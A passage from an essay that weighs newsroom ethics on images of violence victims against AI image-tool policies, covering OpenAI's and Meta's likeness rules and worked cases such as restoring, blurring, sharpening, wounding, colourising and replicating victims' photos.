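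Staff at a provider write the rules and software applies them to billions of requests, so nobody decides on each picture. The provider can still answer for the rules, for example by naming the people responsible and publishing how often its safeguards refuse requests they should allow. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced a policy wrongly. But the person an edit hurts most is often a relative of the victim, who may not have an account, so a provider also needs a way to hear from people who aren't its customers.

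A provider's mistakes can also spread in ways that an editor's don't. Since September 2026, according to OpenAI, people who share a ChatGPT picture have been able to attach the prompt so that others can run it on their own photos. If the filters miss a cruel prompt, other people can reuse it.

| Norm | What it presupposes in a newsroom | What a provider has | Does it carry over? (author's judgement) |
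|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | An original photo, and readers who take the copy as evidence | An upload of unknown origin; every output is new | In changed form: no invented evidence that looks like a photograph |
| Necessity | An audience and a story that the picture serves | A request, often with no stated purpose | Not as a condition, but the model can suggest doing without the real face |
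| Public interest | True information in the picture | Invented detail, which gives no information about the event | Only for concealment and comment |
| Dignity | Somebody who looks at the picture first | Software that examines the upload, the request and the result | Almost whole |
| Family consent | A known victim, reachable relatives and time | A user's unchecked statement | In changed form: required for realistic replicas that do or say something new; otherwise relatives can object afterwards |
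| Telling relatives first | A moment of publication, and knowledge of the death | Usually neither | No; the duty stays with newsrooms and platforms |
| Least graphic version | Several genuine frames | Any number of invented versions | In changed form: cover or crop photographs, keep drawings mild |
| Warnings | Viewers who haven't seen the picture | A user who has, and a file that may travel | In changed form: mark the file as graphic |
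| A named editor's accountability | A person who decided about this picture | People who write rules, and software that applies them | In changed form: the company answers for its rules and hears relatives |

### Joanne Jang's case for freedom

Few people who write such rules have explained their reasoning under their own names. Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, did so in March 2025, the week ChatGPT got its built-in image generator. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) describes a change from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm.

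Jang argues that companies can easily imagine the worst use of a new feature but never see the jokes, keepsakes and ideas that a refusal prevents, so broad restrictions always feel safest. Jang also thinks that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create, and that staff who are uncomfortable with a request should ask whether they expect harm or merely dislike the result. The model had previously refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive.

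OpenAI's early rules for its first image generator, DALL-E, show how a blanket refusal can block legitimate uses along with harmful ones. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces a version that banned uploads of all realistic faces, including the user's own and those of people who had agreed. If OpenAI had kept and enforced that rule, it would have stopped a mother from using its tools to repair a victim's portrait as well as stopping others from degrading it.

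Jang's point about weight also applies to injuries. A filter that rejects a survivor's photo because of the scars an attacker left on her face treats her appearance as the problem. The passage about arbiters is the strongest part of the case, and the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that it resonated with him.

The weakest part is the remedy for people who don't want to appear in pictures. Jang announced an opt-out list so that OpenAI would not have to decide who was important enough to protect. BGR asked where the list was and why OpenAI had not announced it before the launch. UTS (2025), an Australian university, noted that politicians still appeared in generated pictures and wondered whether they had chosen not to opt out or didn't know they could. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked how opting out would work for people who weren't public figures.

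By July 2025, OpenAI's help page offered the form only to public figures. The restriction made some sense for pictures generated from words alone, which seldom resemble private people, but a user can upload a photo of anybody. After complaints about depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. that October, OpenAI let the families of historical figures opt out of Sora, though Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI* reported that the company had not settled who counted as a public figure. It is unclear whether the parents of a murdered shop worker could have filled in the form for her.

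Jang's supporters can reply that the policy always included preventing real harm, and that harm to a bereaved family is real. On this reading, a provider needs a short list of forbidden edits and no general caution about pictures of victims. That is a good reply, but someone at the company still has to decide which edits to forbid. In March 2026 OpenAI argued that if it trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of the good of society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It can limit such judgements but can't avoid them, because allowing an edit, such as putting a corpse in a bikini, is also a moral decision.

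### The case for asking first

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, a model with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. Meta didn't notify the people depicted, and anyone who objected had to change a setting, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The opt-out policy drew objections from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which advised everyone on Instagram to opt out, and from the talent agency CAA, which said that nobody should use a person's name or likeness "without clear, documented consent".

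Meta withdrew the feature that Friday, saying that it had "missed the mark", according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey of Reuters. Objections also came from outside Hollywood and the left. In *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticised the automatic enrolment, while noting that the feature only made it easier to do what the technology already allowed.

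An opt-out relies on a living person hearing about the feature and finding the setting. Meta said that its protections would block violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. But if nobody else had a murdered woman's password, her public account would presumably have remained available for other kinds of pictures. OpenAI had already accepted the principle of consent in October 2025, when it said that all "artists, performers, and individuals" would have the right to determine whether and how others could simulate them (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

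Dead people can no longer consent to the use of their likeness. CAA represents performers, who have agents and contracts, but a shop worker who dies at 30 has probably never documented a wish about her likeness. A rule that strictly required prior consent would therefore forbid her mother to repair a photo of her and a newspaper to blur one. It would also let a living killer veto a cartoon that showed him.

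Supporters of consent can answer most of this objection by limiting the rule to realistic pictures that make people appear to do or say things they never did. The rule would then not cover repairing a crease, covering a face or drawing a cartoon. Under this limited rule, the model wouldn't make a replica of a dead person when nobody can speak for them. This would prevent some harmless tributes, such as a friend's clip of a victim waving, but that loss seems acceptable because the friend still has the photograph.

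### Satire, art and human rights work

In January 2016, after groups of men sexually assaulted women in Cologne on New Year's Eve, the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* printed a cartoon saying that Alan Kurdi would have groped women in Germany if he had grown up. His father said he cried when he saw it. Many readers thought the cartoon was racist, while others took it as an attack on Europeans who had wept for the boy in September and turned against refugees by January.

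A free press has to leave room for a drawing like this, and the preamble to the code that IPSO enforces protects the freedom "to challenge, shock, be satirical". The argument for extending that freedom to image tools is that most people can't draw. BGR objected that cartoonists who mock politicians never needed ChatGPT, and that people recognise a cartoon as satire but may believe a realistic fake. The risk of deception is a good reason to refuse realistic fakes. But the point about cartoonists is a poor reason to refuse drawings, since the same reasoning would let a company withhold any tool from people who lack a skill that others have.

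Art can also refer to a victim without reproducing the victim's image. A few weeks after the cartoon appeared, the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei lay face down on a beach on the Greek island of Lesbos, in Kurdi's position, for a photograph in *India Today*. Many people found it crass, but he used his own body and altered no picture of the child. A model can do something similar by keeping the beach or the empty shoes and leaving out the face. Some artists may object that the real face is the point of the work, but they have other tools, and a company isn't obliged to make a realistic picture of a dead child for everyone who asks.

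Graphic war footage can help human rights workers prove crimes, and a filter that rejects it can obstruct their work. Editing can also protect witnesses. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) replaced the faces of gay people fleeing persecution with those of volunteers, and told viewers so. Blurring would have hidden the witnesses' identities equally well, but also their expressions.

Anyone can claim to be documenting abuses, however, and generated images can weaken the record they are meant to support. In 2023 Amnesty International's Norwegian branch illustrated a report on police violence in Colombia with AI images, saying it wanted to protect protesters from reprisals. Critics spotted mistakes, including the wrong order of colours on a Colombian flag, and pointed out that photojournalists had taken many real photographs. Amnesty removed the images.

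A provider can base permission on the type of edit instead of the user's profession, letting all users hide a person's identity but none add evidence. For work that needs broader permission, OpenAI already grants some partners case-by-case exceptions to its rules after reviewing the proposed use and the safeguards. Its published examples concern national security and law enforcement, but the same procedure would suit an archive of war crimes.

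### Repairing, covering and cleaning a photo

A model can't check what users say about themselves, so it helps to consider what would happen if the story were false. The model can act without proof if a lie would do little harm, but the story should not decide the matter if a lie could badly hurt a family. Asking the user questions is still worthwhile because it can change what an honest person wants, even though it won't catch a liar. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's revised Model Spec directs the model to ask for clarification when needed, or to offer safer alternatives, without substituting its own judgement for the user's.

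Suppose a daughter uploads a creased portrait of her murdered father and asks for a clean print for his funeral. The model should agree without asking for proof of his death. It doesn't know whether she is his daughter or how he died, but a stranger who invented the story would only get a portrait without a crease, which hurts nobody. The newsroom norm that matters here is authenticity, meaning fidelity to his face, so the model should change only the damaged area, as an archivist would, and show the two versions side by side. If the crease runs across his mouth, it should ask for another photo of him.

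Suppose an editor at a news site wants to blur the face of a dead man in a photo of a street. The norm of using the least graphic version decides this case, along with the rules on identifying victims. The model doesn't know whether the man's relatives know of his death, or whether his jacket or the friend kneeling beside him would identify him. It should make the edit anyway, because blurring can only reduce what the picture exposes, and the editor remains responsible for publication. If the assistant can blur the face with ordinary software, it should do so, to keep an AI watermark off a genuine photograph. It can also remind the editor to check whether the man's clothes or companions identify him.

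The case is less straightforward when a teacher asks the model to remove the blood from a press photograph of a wounded demonstrator for a class of 13-year-olds, because making the image less graphic also makes it less authentic. Charles Apple, who first wrote about the *Daily News* edit, advised editors, "If you can't stomach the gore, don't run the photo." Beaujon's *Daily News won't comment on why it altered photo from Boston explosions* quotes this along with a comment from Kenny Irby of Poynter that readers deserve clear disclosure of what they are looking at.

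The model has no information about whether the teacher will tell the pupils that the picture was changed, or whether the edited copy will spread from the school's website and be used as proof that nobody bled. It can prompt the teacher to say whether the class will treat the picture as a record of the event. A teacher who hadn't considered this may then prefer a crop or a visible grey patch. If the teacher still wants the blood gone, the model should use a drawn style or print a line inside the picture stating that AI has removed an injury. The author would not apply the same condition to a patient who wants a gentler hospital photo to send to his children. But if his story were false, the result could be a fake like the one of Arsen Ostrovsky without his bandage, so the invisible watermark should stay.

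### Sharpening a shooting and adding wounds

Suppose a user uploads a dark frame from a phone video and asks the model to make it clear enough to see what the man on the ground is holding. The model should refuse under the newsroom norm of authenticity. The camera did not record the object, so the model would have to invent it, even if the user is honest and has a good reason for asking. Labeling the image would not be enough, since even Senator Durbin's staff mistook a sharpened picture of Alex Pretti's death for a photograph of it.

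The model can still brighten the frame and raise the contrast with ordinary software, enlarge it without adding detail, or suggest looking for footage from another angle. It should also tell the user why it won't go further, because people who know that the detail would be invented may stop wanting it. This approach requires the model to recognise a violent event in a dark, blurred frame, and it will sometimes fail. To cover some of those failures, the model should tell the user that it has made up the features whenever it sharpens any face or hand that is only a few pixels wide.

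A user uploads a smiling portrait of a young woman and asks for a realistic bullet wound in her forehead. The newsroom norm of dignity applies here, and the model should refuse this edit for any photo of an identifiable person. The model has no information about whether she is alive. If she is, the picture may be a threat, and if someone has killed her, the user may be planning to send it to her parents. Meta told Axios that its protections already cover violent imagery of real people.

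Some people have respectable reasons to want such an edit. In 2020 the Italian artist aleXsandro Palombo made posters of Michelle Obama, Angela Merkel and other prominent women with bruised faces, to campaign against domestic violence. A make-up designer may want to plan a film scene on an actor's photo, and a user may want a gory picture of himself for Halloween. The model could ask whether the person in the photo has agreed, but a bully would say yes. The author thinks a provider should accept losing these uses and offer an invented face or an obviously drawn version instead. A film studio can use professional software under its own contracts. A campaign against violence also loses little by using an invented face, as long as it doesn't present the face as a real victim's.

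### A cartoon, a smile and a speech

Suppose a user uploads a news photo of a man shot by police and asks for a political cartoon of him at the gates of heaven while ministers argue over the paperwork. The model should make the cartoon because of the public interest in free expression. The cartoon would deceive nobody, and OpenAI's rule on likenesses, which targets confusion about authenticity, would not seem to forbid it. The model doesn't know what the man believed or how his family will feel, but newspaper cartoonists often don't know either.

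The model should allow the cartoon only in a drawn style. If the user insists on a photographic look, the model should refuse, because a realistic picture can be shared without its caption and mistaken for something else. A cartoon that ridicules the dead man is harder to judge. People couldn't agree on whom the Kurdi cartoon mocked, and a model is unlikely to do better, so the author would allow drawn satire of adult victims, even in bad taste, unless it is sexual or harassing. Child victims should have more protection, as minors do under Jang's policy, and a cartoonist can make the political point without the child's face. A different rule may apply if the cartoon is for an election leaflet, because OpenAI bars political campaigning with its tools.

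Another user has an archive portrait of a prisoner and asks for colour and a slight smile. The model should treat these as separate requests. Experts disagree about the authenticity of colourised photographs. *The art of colorizing black and white photographs of the past* (Eschner, 2021) gives the example of Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother*, where colourisers have to guess whether the jacket was green, brown or even pink. Jordan Lloyd, a professional colouriser, says he would never touch images of genocide victims. Eva Kor, who survived Auschwitz, supported the museum's colouring project because, in her view, colour brings an old picture back to life for teaching. Theary Seng, who survived the Khmer Rouge, said that colour does not add humanity to faces that already have it.

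When survivors disagree, a provider has no good reason to ban colourisation. The model should colour the portrait, present it beside the original and state that the colours are guesses. Many professionals already display both versions together. After the scandal over the prison portraits, Lloyd started a code of conduct, which had 74 signatories by May 2021. They promise to respect the original image and to place their work in context.

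The model should refuse to add a smile to a portrait that looks like one taken by police, a prison or a camp. It may not be able to identify the prison or what happened next, but a number pinned to the chest or a measuring scale on the wall is often enough reason to refuse. Dignity and authenticity both weigh against the edit. The photographer John Vink accused Loughrey of "falsifying history", according to Daily Journal, and Eschner found that VICE had earlier published smiling versions of grim mugshots of Australian women from the 1920s. A user who says that the family asked for the smile may be telling the truth, but if the claim is false or the picture spreads beyond the family, the public will see another prisoner with an invented smile. The family can ask a human retoucher, who can at least talk to them first. If an ordinary family portrait shows no sign of captivity, the model can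 add the smile after reminding the user that the expression will be invented.

In the last request, parents campaigning for gun control want their murdered son to speak in a video. Family consent matters most here, but the provider can't tell from a chat whether the users are his parents, whether both of them agree or what he would have wanted. Even if the family does consent, the words are not his. Semafor reported that the replica of Joaquin Oliver said, "I believe in a mix of stronger gun control laws", but a language model composed that sentence.

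The author thinks a provider should not make such a video on request in a chat, but should offer a slower route in which a member of staff confirms who the parents are and asks whether any close relative objects. The replica should then speak only words that the son wrote or said, with a label on screen throughout. Any new message should come from the parents in their own voices, over real photographs and home videos, and the model can help with that version immediately. For now, OpenAI's ban on political campaigning and lobbying would probably stop the parents from using its tools to make a video that urges Congress to pass a bill, whoever had consented.
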